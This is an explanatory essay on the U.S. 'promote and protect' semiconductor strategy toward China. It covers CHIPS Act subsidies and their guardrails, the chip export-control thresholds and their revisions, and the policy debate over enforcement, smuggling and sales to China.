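# "Promote and protect": the Biden administration's pairing of chip investment with export controls

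## What the phrase meant and where it came from

"Promote and protect" is shorthand for the Biden administration's technology strategy towards China between 2022 and 2024. "Promote" meant public money for chip factories, research and skilled workers in the United States. "Protect" meant restrictions, above all export controls, meant to deny China advanced chips and the machines that make them. Officials and analysts also called the first half "running faster", and officials described the limits of the second as "a small yard with a high fence". Both halves dealt mostly with semiconductors, and AI came into the strategy mainly because it runs on them.

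### Chips, and how a government restricts them

A chip is a piece of semiconductor material carrying many tiny electronic circuits. Logic chips compute, and memory chips store data. Developers train large AI models on large numbers of very advanced logic chips, such as Nvidia's A100, working together. This makes hardware the part of AI that a government can most easily restrict. The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, an advisory body set up by Congress, explained in its *Blueprint for Action* (2021) that AI algorithms are too widely available for export controls to be effective, while some essential hardware comes from only one country or a small group of allies.

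The companies that design chips often don't make them. *Ensuring Long-Term U.S. Leadership in Semiconductors*, a January 2017 report to President Obama from the scientists and executives on the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST), described this split. U.S.-based firms had taken about half of world chip sales for two decades. Yet the American share of world manufacturing capacity had fallen from 42 percent in 1980 to about 13 percent in 2015, because many firms had moved their factories abroad or gone "fabless", designing chips and paying another company to make them. Nvidia is fabless, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes its most advanced processors. High costs keep the number of manufacturers low. By 2017, a new factory for advanced logic chips in the United States was expected to cost well over $12 billion, up from less than $5 billion five years earlier.

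A separate group of companies builds the manufacturing equipment. When the commission wrote *Blueprint for Action*, China was the world's largest importer of these machines, and none of the largest or most sophisticated equipment makers was Chinese.

An export control is a rule that forbids sending an item or know-how abroad, or requires a government licence to do so. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces the controls on goods with both civilian and military uses. *The Decisive Decade*, a national security strategy the department published in December 2024, describes several kinds of rule. Some cover any product above a given level of technical performance. Others cover an activity, such as building supercomputers in an adversary's country, or particular organisations named on the Entity List. "Foreign direct product" rules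 cover goods made outside the United States with certain American software, technology or equipment, so they can bind a factory in Asia. For decades BIS used such powers mainly to slow the spread of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and to hold back adversaries' armed forces.

### The pairing before Biden

The pairing predates Biden. A 2017 report by Obama's science advisers, the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST), already used both verbs, calling for policy to promote innovation in semiconductors while protecting against specific security risks. It clearly put promotion first, and gave export controls and the screening of foreign investment, coordinated with allies, a supporting role. The first of its six principles was "Win the race by running faster". PCAST argued that policy could slow the spread of technology but not stop it, and that China would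 advance whatever the United States did. It also thought that slowing China should not be the main aim, because the United States would gain little in living standards or military strength by staying ahead without innovating.

"Running faster" was also a more modest idea than it became under Biden. The panel had in mind research funding, talent, tax reform, quicker permits and a set of "moonshot" projects. It wrote that it was not the American government's role to allocate capital to particular firms or sectors. Little more than five years later, Congress voted tens of billions of dollars for the semiconductor industry.

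The first Trump administration's National Security Strategy (White House, 2017) included a section called "Promote and Protect the U.S. National Security Innovation Base". The "innovation base" meant the country's network of universities, laboratories and companies. Nearly everything in the section concerns protection: theft of intellectual property, visas for foreign science students, and stronger powers for CFIUS, the committee that reviews foreign purchases of American firms.

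Three years later the two verbs became the pillars of the White House's *National Strategy for Critical and Emerging Technologies* (2020). Pillar I was to promote the innovation base through education, research budgets, private capital and lighter regulation. Pillar II was to protect America's technological advantage, and its nine priority actions included export controls. The strategy covered twenty fields, including AI and semiconductors. It called the pillars "interrelated" because, for example, investors have more reason to pay for innovation when the law protects intellectual property. The U.S. Department of Energy's *U.S. Energy Secretary Brouillette Applauds National Strategy for Critical and Emerging Technologies* (2020), released the same day, used the two verbs together to sum up the strategy. The same administration began the current run of restrictions on China, although Mastanduno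 (2025) notes that it aimed them at specific firms, notably the telecoms company Huawei.

The AI commission linked the two halves more closely. It asked the president to issue an executive order with four guiding principles: controls would not replace investment and innovation; strategies to promote and to protect American leadership would be "integrated and mutually reinforcing"; controls on AI-related technology would target discrete chokepoints, in coordination with allies; and investment screening would widen. The commission's *Blueprint for Action* also gave an example of this integration. The United States, the Netherlands and Japan would deny China their best lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon, while an American tax credit encouraged chipmaking at home. Together these measures were meant to keep the United States two generations ahead of China in advanced chips.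 A fixed lead was still the usual goal, but Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, rejected that part of the approach the following year.

### Sullivan's speech of September 2022

Sullivan spoke on 16 September 2022 at a technology summit in Washington, five weeks after Biden signed the CHIPS Act and three weeks before BIS issued its sweeping controls on chip exports to China. In the White House's published text, the strategy has four pillars: investing in the science and technology ecosystem, nurturing talent in science and engineering, protecting technology advantages, and deepening alliances. Sullivan expected the most important technologies of the coming decade to be computing (chips, quantum systems and AI), biotechnology, and clean energy.

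Under the third pillar, Sullivan said American policy had followed a "sliding scale", in which the country needed to stay only a couple of generations ahead of its competitors. In the sentence that drew the most attention, he said it now had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in foundational technologies such as advanced logic and memory chips.

Suppose the newest American chips are tenth-generation and the rule is to stay two generations ahead. China may then buy eighth-generation chips, and ninth-generation ones once the eleventh generation arrives. Under a policy of keeping the largest possible lead, the limit can stay at the eighth generation while American chips improve, widening the gap with each new generation. That policy also gives officials a reason to restrict the machines China might use to build its own chips, because banning chip sales does little to preserve the lead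 if China can soon make the chips itself.

Sullivan also saw a use for export controls beyond their older preventive one. He argued that the restrictions the United States and its allies had placed on Russia after the invasion of Ukraine showed that controls could hurt an adversary and wear down its military over time. The same pillar included investment screening, cybersecurity and the "guardrails" on the CHIPS Act, which limit what firms receiving the money may do in China. Those guardrails are conditions on "promote" spending, so the two halves overlapped even in the original speech.

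The speech includes the phrase "protecting our technology advantages," which is almost word for word the title of the second Trump pillar, but it does not call the strategy "promote and protect."

### What analysts called it, and what officials said

Analysts supplied the labels "promote" and "protect." In November 2022, Peter Engelke of the Atlantic Council and Emily Weinstein of Georgetown University wrote *Designing domestic and multilateral strategies for maintaining technological superiority*, a report on a workshop of experts and officials. They sorted American policy into "protect" measures, such as the new chip controls, and "run faster" (or "promote") measures, such as the CHIPS Act.

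The following April, Martijn Rasser, former director of the technology programme at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, reduced Sullivan's four pillars to "promote, protect, and partner" in his *Testimony before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission* (Rasser, 2023). Investment and talent together made up "promote", the third pillar was "protect", and alliances were "partner". He considered the new baseline, the largest possible lead, the most important part of the speech. The two-word phrase omits "partner", although Rasser thought neither of the other agendas would work without coordination among the leading technological democracies. China's dependence on a handful of American, Dutch and Japanese equipment makers gives Washington leverage only if the Netherlands and Japan cooperate.

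The Commerce Department, which ran both the chip subsidies and the export controls, used looser vocabulary. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo told reporters on 29 November 2022, "We have to run faster and out innovate and keep pushing" (Shepardson, 2022, *Commerce secretary to tout U.S. strategy to counter China*, Reuters). She was previewing a speech she would give the next day at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, but the prepared text, *Remarks by U.S. Secretary of Commerce Gina Raimondo*, does not contain "run faster". It divides the strategy into four components: investment in American innovation, stronger defences against China, work with allies, and continued trade with China alongside cooperation on matters such as climate change. The speech does use "promote", but mostly about trade. Raimondo wanted to promote commerce with China wherever that did not threaten security or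 human rights, which is nearly the reverse of what analysts meant by the word.

Her deputy, Don Graves, had earlier come closer to Rasser's scheme. *Remarks by Deputy Secretary of Commerce Don Graves*, a speech to a technology trade association in January 2023, lists three tasks for the department: reinvesting in the industrial base and its workforce, protecting America's technological advantage from "malign actors", and expanding international partnerships. Graves credited Sullivan with identifying the technologies that mattered.

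In remarks at Georgetown, excerpted in the trade newsletter WTTL's *Estevez at CSET*, Alan Estevez, the under secretary in charge of BIS, called the CHIPS Act "offense" and export controls the core of "defense". He thought that stopping China's military modernisation was close to impossible and that the controls would only make it slower and more expensive.

In October 2024 Biden signed a National Security Memorandum on AI that made it government policy to promote progress, innovation and competition in American AI development, and to protect the American AI sector against foreign intelligence threats. Here "protect" meant guarding AI developers against spies, whereas with chips it had meant refusing to sell. The memorandum's use of the word was closer to the Trump White House's in 2017.

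The U.S. Department of Commerce's strategy followed in December. The department wrote that research, support for industry and a healthy business environment would help the United States "run faster", but that it was "equally important" to "slow down" adversaries who would use American inventions to threaten American security. Eight years earlier, Obama's advisers had used the same metaphor to argue that running faster should take clear priority over slowing adversaries down. The department shared some of their realism, and expected that delay and higher costs for an adversary's military would often be the best achievable result.

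### A small yard with a high fence

The Biden administration described how much "protect" should cover with the image of a high barrier around a small yard, which began as an argument for controlling less. In April 2010 the Obama White House complained that the export control system "tries to protect too much". Its reform would "build high walls around a smaller yard", according to a fact sheet quoted in the Federation of American Scientists' *Export Control Policy as a Guide to Secrecy Reform*. In a speech the same day, Robert Gates, then defence secretary, called for higher walls around "fewer, more critical items", as the Space Foundation's *Gates Announces Export Reform* (2010) recorded. Arms Control Today's *Gates Outlines Export Control Overhaul* quoted the maxim he borrowed from Frederick the Great: "he who defends everything, defends nothing".

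Lorand Laskai of the Council on Foreign Relations and Samm Sacks of the Center for Strategic and International Studies brought the idea into the debate about China. In *The Right Way to Protect America's Innovation Advantage* (2018), an essay for *Foreign Affairs*, they credited Gates with the phrase "small yard, high fence" and explained it as being selective about which technologies to protect and aggressive in protecting them. They objected to the Trump administration's apparent wish to separate the American and Chinese technology sectors altogether. American chip companies earned large profits in China and spent much of them on research, so restricting too many technologies would weaken the industry the restrictions were supposed to protect.

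Sullivan used the phrase "small yard, high fence" in a speech on 12 October 2022, days after BIS issued the new chip controls. He said that think tanks and universities had cited the concept for years, and that "We are now implementing it" (White House, 2022). Chokepoints for foundational technologies had to be inside the yard, he said, and the fence had to be high. Gates had wanted to reduce a range of controls that had grown too large, while Sullivan was adding controls and used the image to reassure listeners that most trade would go on as before. Mastanduno also reads the phrase as meaning that the administration would cut off advanced technology with military relevance and leave broader commerce with China alone.

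According to Sullivan, a technology belongs in the yard if much else depends on it and if the United States and its allies control a chokepoint that China can't avoid. Advanced chips and chipmaking equipment meet both conditions, but many other technologies don't meet the second. Rasser pointed out that such clear points of leverage are rare, and in 2023 saw limited scope for controlling AI beyond specific hardware. Estevez saw the same difficulty in biotechnology, where a useful control requires a chokepoint and the same machine may be used for both weapons work and cancer research.

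The image doesn't specify how small the yard should be, and senior officials described its contents differently within weeks of each other. Sullivan had called for the largest possible lead in "certain technologies", with advanced chips as the example. At MIT, Raimondo applied the same aim to all three families of technology, which would also put biotechnology and clean energy in the yard.

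## The case for doing both, and how the two halves worked

Supporters of the pairing thought each half had a weakness that the other could cover. If the United States only invests, a rival can still gain from its advances by buying the best chips and machines, hiring experienced engineers, or attracting new factories from the same companies Washington is subsidising. If it only restricts exports, it gains some time while the rival develops substitutes, but American firms lose sales that would have helped to pay for research. Doing both should block some of the ways a rival can gain from American advances and let the United States use the extra time to build up its own industry.

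Alan Estevez, the head of BIS, argued along these lines at a CNAS event in October 2022, three weeks after the bureau issued its new chip rule. In the transcript, CNAS's *A Conversation with Under Secretary of Commerce Alan F. Estevez* (2022), he expected China to spend heavily on replacing American technology and did not discount its ingenuity. He thought the controls had slowed China enough for now, but that the United States and its allies also had to keep advancing, with help from the CHIPS Act. He summed up his framework as "protect what we must, promote where we can". By "promote" he probably meant trade rather than investment in chips, as Raimondo did in her speech at MIT, since he said it while denying that Washington wanted to cut economic ties with China.

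Sullivan (2024) gave a fuller defence near the end of Biden's term, in *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan at the Brookings Institution*. He argued that markets invest too little in some important sectors, and that a country which can no longer build things may lose the ability to invent them. He defended export controls on the grounds that it made no sense to let companies sell technology that could give a rival a military advantage, but he said it would be a mistake to return to the Cold War, when rivals barely traded. He admitted that the investment half was incomplete, because Congress still had not funded the "science" part of the CHIPS and Science Act, while China was raising its science and technology budget by 10 percent a year.

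The two halves fit together better for the country than for individual companies. Nvidia lost sales because of the controls on AI chips, but it owns no chip factories, and most of the CHIPS Act money pays for factories. American makers of chipmaking tools can claim a tax credit for building plants at home, but the credit does not replace a lost customer in China.

### Choosing what to control

A week before the October 2022 rule, Tarun Chhabra, the senior director for technology on Biden's National Security Council, gave two tests that officials used to choose which technologies to restrict. His remarks appear in Brookings' *Global China* (2022), a transcript of the discussion. First, the technology should be hard to replicate, since there is little point in restricting something a rival can quickly copy. Second, no foreign firm should be ready to take over the market, because then the American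 company loses the business and China gets the technology anyway.

Chipmaking tools clearly pass the first test. Chhabra thought China could eventually build its own, but only slowly and at great cost. Whether they pass the second test depends on allies. Estevez said the eleven or so American tools on the October list had no foreign competition yet, but that ASML of the Netherlands and Tokyo Electron of Japan could develop equivalents. He expected a deal with their governments before that happened, and called the American decision to go first a "down payment". The Dutch and Japanese governments agreed to limit their own exports in January 2023.

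By October 2024 Sullivan had a list of four questions:

- Which technologies are, or will become, foundational to national security?
- Where does the United States have an advantage that rivals will try hardest to erase, and where is it behind?
- Could rivals quickly find substitutes, at home or in other countries?
- How broad a coalition could Washington build and sustain around the control?

The last two questions are close to Chhabra's tests. None of the four is about what a control would cost American companies, and Estevez told the CNAS audience that his bureau did not balance trade against national security. He checked whether a product was available elsewhere, but only because blocking something that anyone can buy achieves nothing. So the cost to American firms was part of the argument for pairing controls with investment, but it had little formal role in deciding what to control.

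### What the CHIPS Act paid for

Biden signed the CHIPS Act in August 2022, after more than two years of debate in Congress. Lawmakers had several worries. The American share of world chipmaking capacity had fallen to about 10 percent by 2020, and none of the most advanced capacity was in the United States. A war or a typhoon in East Asia could interrupt supply, and shortages during the pandemic had already forced carmakers to cut production. Sargent, Sutter and Singh (2023), in *Frequently Asked Questions*, a guide written for Congress by its research service, break down the $52.7 billion that the act provided for semiconductors:

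| Purpose | Amount |
|---|---|
| Incentives to build, expand and equip factories | $39 billion |
| Research and development, including a national semiconductor centre | $11 billion |
| Defence research and prototyping | $2 billion |
| Work with foreign governments on supply chains and secure telecoms | $0.5 billion |
| Workforce training through the National Science Foundation | $0.2 billion |

Chip factories cost more to build and run in the United States than in East Asia, partly because governments there subsidise them, and the incentives were meant to close that gap. Of the $39 billion, Congress reserved $2 billion for older kinds of chip. The Commerce Department could also use up to $6 billion to support as much as $75 billion in loans and loan guarantees, because a loan costs the government much less than its face value if the borrower repays it. For any award above $3 billion, the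 president had to certify that the larger sum was necessary.

On top of the $52.7 billion, a tax credit originally returned 25 percent of what a company invested in qualifying chip or chip-equipment plants. A company that spent $20 billion on eligible buildings and machines would get $5 billion back. Congress raised the rate to 35 percent in July 2025, which would make the same credit $7 billion. According to Instead's *Section 48D credit rises to 35%* (2026), the higher rate covers property that comes into service after 31 December 2025. Under the current statute, reproduced in PolicyRisk's *Title 26, §48D*, the credit does not apply if construction begins after 31 December 2026. The Trump administration has made this part of "promote" more generous but has not yet made it permanent.

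### The guardrails

A grant for a factory in Arizona frees the recipient's own cash for a factory in China. Members of Congress who wanted a harder line on China feared this, so they insisted on the guardrails, which put both halves of the strategy, subsidy and restriction, into one contract. In *CHIPS China Guardrails*, an article for the newsletter ChinaTalk, Ebrahimi (2023) noted that no other chipmaking country had attached such terms to its subsidies. He also thought the design weakened industry opposition, because each company could decide whether the money was worth the restrictions.

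The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency that runs the subsidy programme, issued its final rule in September 2023. *Preventing the Improper Use of CHIPS Act Funding* (2023) bars a recipient and the other companies in its corporate group from materially expanding chipmaking in China, Russia, Iran or North Korea for ten years after the award. NIST's *Frequently Asked Questions* on the rule explains that an existing plant may add 5 percent to the wafer capacity it has when the company signs the award agreement, or 10 percent if it makes legacy chips, over the whole ten years. Only growth from new cleanrooms, production lines or other physical space counts, so a company can still increase output within its existing space.

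Building a new plant also counts as expansion. A subsidised company may build one only for legacy chips, and only if at least 85 percent of the plant's output by value goes into finished products used in the country where it stands. It can therefore build a plant in China to make chips for Chinese cars, but not one that mainly supplies the rest of the world. Chhabra cited this condition as evidence that the act had two aims: to protect America's technological lead by limiting advanced production, and to keep the United States from depending further on Chinese-made chips by limiting legacy production.

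The rule's definition of a legacy chip nearly matches the line in the export controls. The cut-offs are the same for the two main kinds of memory, but the guardrails are stricter for logic chips. A legacy logic chip must be of the 28-nanometre generation or older, while the October 2022 controls start at 16 or 14 nanometres. A 22-nanometre chip with the older, flat type of transistor falls between the two. Chinese factories can still make it under the export controls, but a CHIPS Act recipient can't build a new plant in China to do so.

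The guardrails also ban joint research and technology licensing with "foreign entities of concern" on technologies that raise national security concerns. The ban lasts for the term of the award, which may be shorter or longer than ten years. TSMC and a trade group representing Samsung wanted the ban to cover only organisations already on American export control lists. NIST refused, because it thought companies taking public money should meet a higher standard than export law sets for everyone else. Industry won exceptions for patents, technical standards, research within a single corporate group, and repairs. NIST also narrowed the definition so that a Chinese citizen working lawfully in the United States would not count as a foreign entity of concern.

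A company that breaks either promise may have to repay its whole award. Companies must notify the Commerce Department before any significant expansion, and the department can order them to abandon it. If a company goes ahead, the government recovers the full subsidy as a debt, unless the company agrees to measures that reduce the security risk and carries them out.

### The October 2022 rule

The guardrails bind only companies that accept the subsidy, but the export controls of 7 October 2022 apply to everyone. The controls work in four connected steps.

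A seller needs a licence to send China any chip above a set level of performance, or a computer containing one. BIS reviews most applications under a "presumption of denial", meaning it expects to refuse them. A separate provision also requires a licence for many less powerful chips if the seller knows they will go into a Chinese supercomputer capable of at least 100 petaflops, or 100 million billion high-precision calculations a second.

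**Chipmaking tools.** The rule also restricts the equipment China would need to make advanced chips. It adds certain machines to the control list and requires a licence for other American goods going to factories in China that make advanced chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022) gives the cut-offs: logic chips at 16 or 14 nanometres or below with non-flat transistors, working memory (DRAM) at 18 nanometres or less, and flash storage with 128 layers or more. BIS applies the presumption of denial to Chinese-owned factories and decides case by case for foreign companies' factories in China, such as those of South Korean memory makers. The rule also restricts parts for building the machines, so that China can't easily copy the equipment it can no longer buy.

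American citizens, permanent residents and companies need a licence to help develop or produce advanced chips at those factories, even when the goods involved are not American. Earlier rules generally applied only if the person knew the work would support weapons or military intelligence. BIS argued that China's policy of merging its civilian and military industries made this too hard to determine. The change surprised many companies. Estevez said he was targeting people who made decisions or worked on production lines, not "the billing clerk".

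A new foreign direct product rule extends the chip limits to foreign factories that rely on American technology, as nearly every advanced one does, so a Chinese company can't avoid the controls by designing a powerful AI chip and paying TSMC to make it in Taiwan. BIS applied a wider version of the rule to 28 Chinese organisations on its Entity List.

The Bureau of Industry and Security staggered the steps. The limits on tools began at once, those on people five days later, and those on chips two weeks after the announcement. In the full text, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), the bureau expected the new chip controls alone to bring in 1,600 more licence applications a year.

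### How the chip threshold works

Under the October 2022 rule, a chip needed a licence only if it reached two limits. The first was 600 gigabytes a second for the speed at which it exchanges data with other chips, which matters when many chips train a model together. The second was 4,800 for processing power, calculated as trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation.

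Nvidia's A100 performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second. Multiplying 312 by 16 gives 4,992, which is 4 percent over the limit. The chip's connection runs at 600 gigabytes a second, exactly at the other limit. Nvidia also advertises twice as many operations a second for calculations that skip zeros, but the rule counts only ordinary, "dense" calculations.

The controls applied only to chips that reached both limits, so Nvidia could avoid them by lowering one number. Within weeks it offered Chinese customers the A800, which had the same processing power as the A100 but a connection slowed to 400 gigabytes a second. The slower connection made linking many chips together somewhat less efficient.

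BIS closed this gap in October 2023. It dropped connection speed from the test and controlled any chip scoring 4,800 or more. It also introduced "performance density", the score divided by the chip's area in square millimetres, so that buyers couldn't replace one large chip with several small, powerful ones. Chips scoring at least 2,400 were controlled if their density reached 1.6, and chips scoring at least 1,600 if it reached 3.2. BIS also extended the licence requirement to dozens of other countries to make it harder to route chips to China through third parties.

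Nvidia then designed the H20 to fit under the new limits. It performs about 148 trillion 16-bit operations a second, which gives it a score of 2,368. Dividing that score by the chip's area of about 814 square millimetres yields a density of roughly 2.9.

| Chip | Score | Connection (gigabytes a second) | October 2022 rule | October 2023 rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | Controlled | Controlled |
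| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | Allowed | Controlled |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | Allowed | Allowed |

The H20 is much weaker than the A100 by this measure, so the revision reduced what China could buy. But the rule did not cover how fast a chip reads its memory, which matters a great deal for running trained AI models, and the H20 does this very quickly. Each redesign also preserved some of Nvidia's Chinese sales. By setting the threshold, BIS therefore decides how much revenue American firms keep and how much computing power China gets.

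Paul Scharre of CNAS asked Estevez whether the limit would rise as chips improved. Estevez said he expected it to stay where it was, which fit Sullivan's aim of the largest possible lead.

### What CNAS recommended

CNAS had proposed a similar combination before Biden took office. In 2019 and 2020, its researchers called for more public research funding, easier immigration for skilled workers, and joint controls on chipmaking tools by the main producing countries. Biden's strategy followed much of this, except that the United States acted first and brought in the Netherlands and Japan afterwards.

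CNAS's *Dual-Use Technology and U.S. Export Controls* (2023) called for more lasting arrangements. The existing international body for such controls, the Wassenaar Arrangement, works by consensus, so Russia, as a member, can block new rules. The paper proposed a separate group of technologically advanced democracies that could agree on controls aimed at particular countries. It also urged Congress to fund a Commerce Department unit to study the long-term economic effects of export controls, as the Treasury was already doing for sanctions.

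In January 2024, Emily Kilcrease, who directed CNAS's work on economics and security, told the Senate Banking Committee that the government had no overall economic security strategy. Testifying in a personal capacity, Kilcrease said that each department published its own strategy, which tended to be a "greatest hits list" of things it already did. In the testimony, available as CNAS's *U.S. Economic Security Strategy, Authorities, and Bureaucratic Capacity* (2024), Kilcrease argued that Congress should require a single strategy that defined the economic relationship the United States wanted with China and set measurable plans for reaching it.

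Kilcrease also wanted a larger budget for BIS, full-time planning staff, and offices to evaluate whether controls worked and how they affected American competitiveness. The bureau had taken on a much bigger job with modest resources. In 2022 it had one export control officer in Beijing, although Estevez pointed out that this officer could draw on some 200 agents and American intelligence. Evaluation mattered because controls that only one country applies weaken over time. When the United States restricted satellite technology, European firms kept working with China, so American companies lost revenue and China's progress hardly slowed.

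In the testimony, Kilcrease approved of combining chip controls with subsidies but warned that the combination gave China a strong reason to put more money into legacy chips. Beijing wants a large chip industry, and if it can't buy the tools for advanced chips, it will make more of the chips it already can. The United States could then face a surge of cheap Chinese legacy chips. More export controls would not help, since China already has the technology. Tariffs, import restrictions, government purchasing rules and limits on American investment in China might help, but Kilcrease was unsure that they could slow China's growth without harming the United States.

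In 2022 Estevez reassured the CNAS audience that the rule left China free to make legacy chips, such as those used in washing machines and airbags, which he said the world needed. The CHIPS Act had set aside only $2 billion of its $39 billion in factory incentives for making such chips in the United States.

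## Rival views: invest first, restrict harder or sell more

Few critics of the strategy wanted to abandon either chip investment or export controls completely. They disagreed about which mattered more, how strictly the United States should enforce the controls, and how many technologies the controls should cover. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo, whose department ran both programs, was one of the bluntest critics.

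### Investment before restriction

Raimondo told The Wall Street Journal a month before Biden left office that "Trying to hold China back is a fool's errand" and that the CHIPS Act "matters more than export controls" (Ward and Fitch 2024, *Raimondo*). She also called the controls "speed bumps", according to Asia Times. She had asked for more money for the controls a year earlier (Martin 2023, *‘We cannot let China get these chips’*) and hadn't turned against them since. Her argument in 2024 was much like the one Obama's science advisers made in 2017, that restrictions only slow a rival down, so investment comes first.

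Chip companies and their supporters had an economic argument for the same ranking, which the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, made in *Stronger Semiconductor Export Controls on China Will Likely Harm Allied Semiconductor Competitiveness* (2023). Designing a chip and making the first one costs billions of dollars, but later copies cost far less. Most of the income from extra sales is therefore profit, which can pay for research on the next generation.

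Chip sales to China were large enough that losing them could hurt American firms. *Collateral Damage*, a July 2024 paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, reports that China made 31.4 percent of the world's chip purchases in 2022 and that American firms had 53.4 percent of the Chinese market. Together, these figures put American firms' sales to China at about a sixth of the world total. The controls covered only the advanced part of that trade, but the paper describes a worst case in which they start a "death spiral," with lower revenue leading to less research, weaker products and still lower revenue.

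A second CSIS argument was that American firms may not win back Chinese customers lost to export controls, even if Washington later lifts them. *The Double-Edged Sword of Semiconductor Export Controls*, by Whitney, Schleich and Reinsch, describes two ways Chinese firms can respond. They can "design out" American technology by finding another supplier for the same part, or "design around" it by inventing something that makes the part unnecessary. As an example of designing around, CSIS's *Designing Out U.S. Technology* describes a Chinese cryptocurrency-mining chip that stacks logic directly on top of memory, which improves performance without a more advanced manufacturing process. The research was paid for by Applied Materials and Onto Innovation, two American chipmaking equipment companies with an interest in looser rules.

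In August 2024 two California Democrats, Representative Zoe Lofgren and Senator Alex Padilla, made a version of this case to Alan Estevez at BIS. In a letter published by House Science Committee Democrats (2024), they supported targeted controls and said that neither they nor the companies they had spoken to wanted to return to the Chinese market. They objected to the United States acting alone. Japan and the Netherlands had no equivalent of the Entity List, gave out licences more readily, and did not control memory chips or the tools to make them.

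The letter gave examples of what followed. Lam Research, a Californian toolmaker, had a world monopoly on certain machines for etching memory chips until it had to stop work at the Chinese memory maker YMTC in late 2022. Tokyo Electron, which was working in the same factory, quickly developed a similar machine and took over the business. ASML's revenue from China rose 161 percent between 2022 and 2023. Chhabra's test about foreign competitors was meant to prevent such cases. Lofgren and Padilla asked BIS to pause new unilateral controls until it could show that they would not damage American competitiveness. They warned that another round could "undercut the entire purpose of the CHIPS Act".

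Estevez answered most of these points in an interview with The Wire China in 2026, more than a year after leaving office. He agreed with Raimondo that controls only buy time. He didn't accept that they had pushed China into building its own industry, because Beijing had announced that aim in its Made in China 2025 plan, seven years before the October 2022 rule. CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls* supports his timeline. China's state chip fund invested in AMEC, a local toolmaker, in 2015, and the country made its greatest progress in sectors that faced no export controls.

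This shows that the Chinese government wanted independence before 2022, but it is weaker evidence of what Chinese companies wanted, since they had often preferred better American machines to subsidised local ones. The controls gave Chinese factories a reason to spend years helping local suppliers improve, which they had little reason to do while they could still buy from Lam.

Estevez had less to say about lost revenue. He quoted Raimondo's line "Democracy is good for business" without elaborating. He said that BIS had considered the effect on industry before each major control. At a CSIS event in January 2025, transcribed as *Reflecting on the Commerce Department’s Role in Protecting Critical Technology*, he accepted that hurting a company so much that it stopped innovating would itself be a security risk. He therefore shared the premise of the revenue argument but disagreed about how close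 American firms were to that point.

### Too slow and too porous

David Feith of the Hudson Institute, another Washington think tank, had nearly the opposite complaint. In *AI and the American Dream*, his June 2026 testimony to the Senate Banking Committee, Feith (2026) argued that controls work when they hit a real chokepoint. He said the best example was extreme ultraviolet lithography, the most advanced way of printing circuits. American and Dutch officials have coordinated since 2019 to keep the machines from China. But he argued that Washington had left too many ways around its other rules.

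One weakness of the controls was delay. The Netherlands announced its limits on chipmaking tools five months after the October 2022 rule, and Japan's followed in July 2023. *As Large of a Lead as Possible* (Klumpp and Hensing 2024), a study for the Global Public Policy Institute in Berlin, notes that ASML's sales figures suggest Chinese companies rushed to order slightly older lithography machines before the limits took effect. The American rules also left a gap. At the January 2025 event, Gregory Allen of CSIS pointed out that the Chinese company DeepSeek had trained a leading model on Nvidia's H800, a chip that the first, badly drawn threshold allowed.

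Smuggling was another problem. Feith cited an independent estimate that chips with the combined power of between 290,000 and 1.6 million Nvidia H100s had reached China illegally by the end of 2025. The median was equivalent to about 660,000 H100s, or roughly a third of China's total computing power for AI. In March 2026 federal prosecutors charged a co-founder of Super Micro, a large server maker, over an alleged $2.5 billion scheme to send restricted Nvidia chips to China through Malaysia.

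Chinese companies can also rent chips in data centres in Southeast Asia, the Middle East or even Virginia and use them over the internet. Traditional export controls apply when an item crosses a border, and renting chips this way doesn't move anything across one. Biden's officials issued a restriction on remote access in their last days in office, but the Trump administration undid it and had not replaced it when Feith testified.

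Feith considered chipmaking equipment the most important gap in the controls, because a smuggled chip adds computing power once, while a machine can produce chips for years. In his testimony, he backed several bills before Congress. The MATCH Act would press the Netherlands and Japan to adopt American limits on equipment and, if they refused, apply American law to their exports through the foreign direct product rule. Other bills would require technical measures against smuggling and extend the controls to rented computing.

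Estevez blamed much of the leakage on his old bureau's lack of resources. In January 2025 he said that its core budget had been essentially flat since 2010, while its licensing work had at least doubled. Its computers were so old that staff had to search by hand for the licences a blacklisted company had received. In 2026 he put the number of enforcement agents at about 175. They can't easily stop a chip that is made in Taiwan, sold legally in a third country and then smuggled into China, because it may never enter the United States.

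He doubted that smuggling could supply the volume China needed, and called it "A little drip here, a little drip there". That is hard to reconcile with the estimate Feith used, since a third of a country's computing power would be much more than a drip. But the estimate is very uncertain, with a top figure more than five times its bottom one.

Estevez also opposed the MATCH Act. He thought a blanket use of the foreign direct product rule would leave Washington no room to negotiate, and he had earlier questioned using it against a country that hosts American troops and lies within range of an adversary's missiles. But he said some governments preferred the United States to invoke the rule, because they could then blame Washington for the lost sales. He believed that negotiation had brought allied and American limits "close to parity", with some exceptions. For example, Dutch and Japanese firms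 are still allowed to do routine servicing on machines in China, while American firms are not.

Feith and Estevez would both welcome more money for BIS, but they would still disagree about how much pressure to put on allies. Feith sees continued Dutch and Japanese sales as the main weakness in the controls, whereas Estevez saw them partly as a concession needed to keep those governments involved.

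### Selling more, and the second Trump administration

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, argued for selling to China. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) quotes an April 2026 podcast interview in which he said that "to concede that market" was "a disservice to our country". On this view, developers who write software for American chips will find it hard to switch, so sales create a lasting dependence. If Washington blocks the sales, Huawei gets the customers and the revenue and experience it needs to improve its own chips.

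The second Trump administration moved towards this view without fully adopting it. Its first statements were closer to Biden's policy. In April 2025 Michael Kratsios, the White House technology adviser, promised "a strategy of both promotion and protection" and "strict and simple export controls", as The Washington Times (2025) reported. The same month the administration blocked sales of the H20, the chip Nvidia had designed to stay within Biden's limits. Feith summarises the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 as calling for denying adversaries advanced computing power and tightening controls on chipmaking equipment, including its key subsystems.

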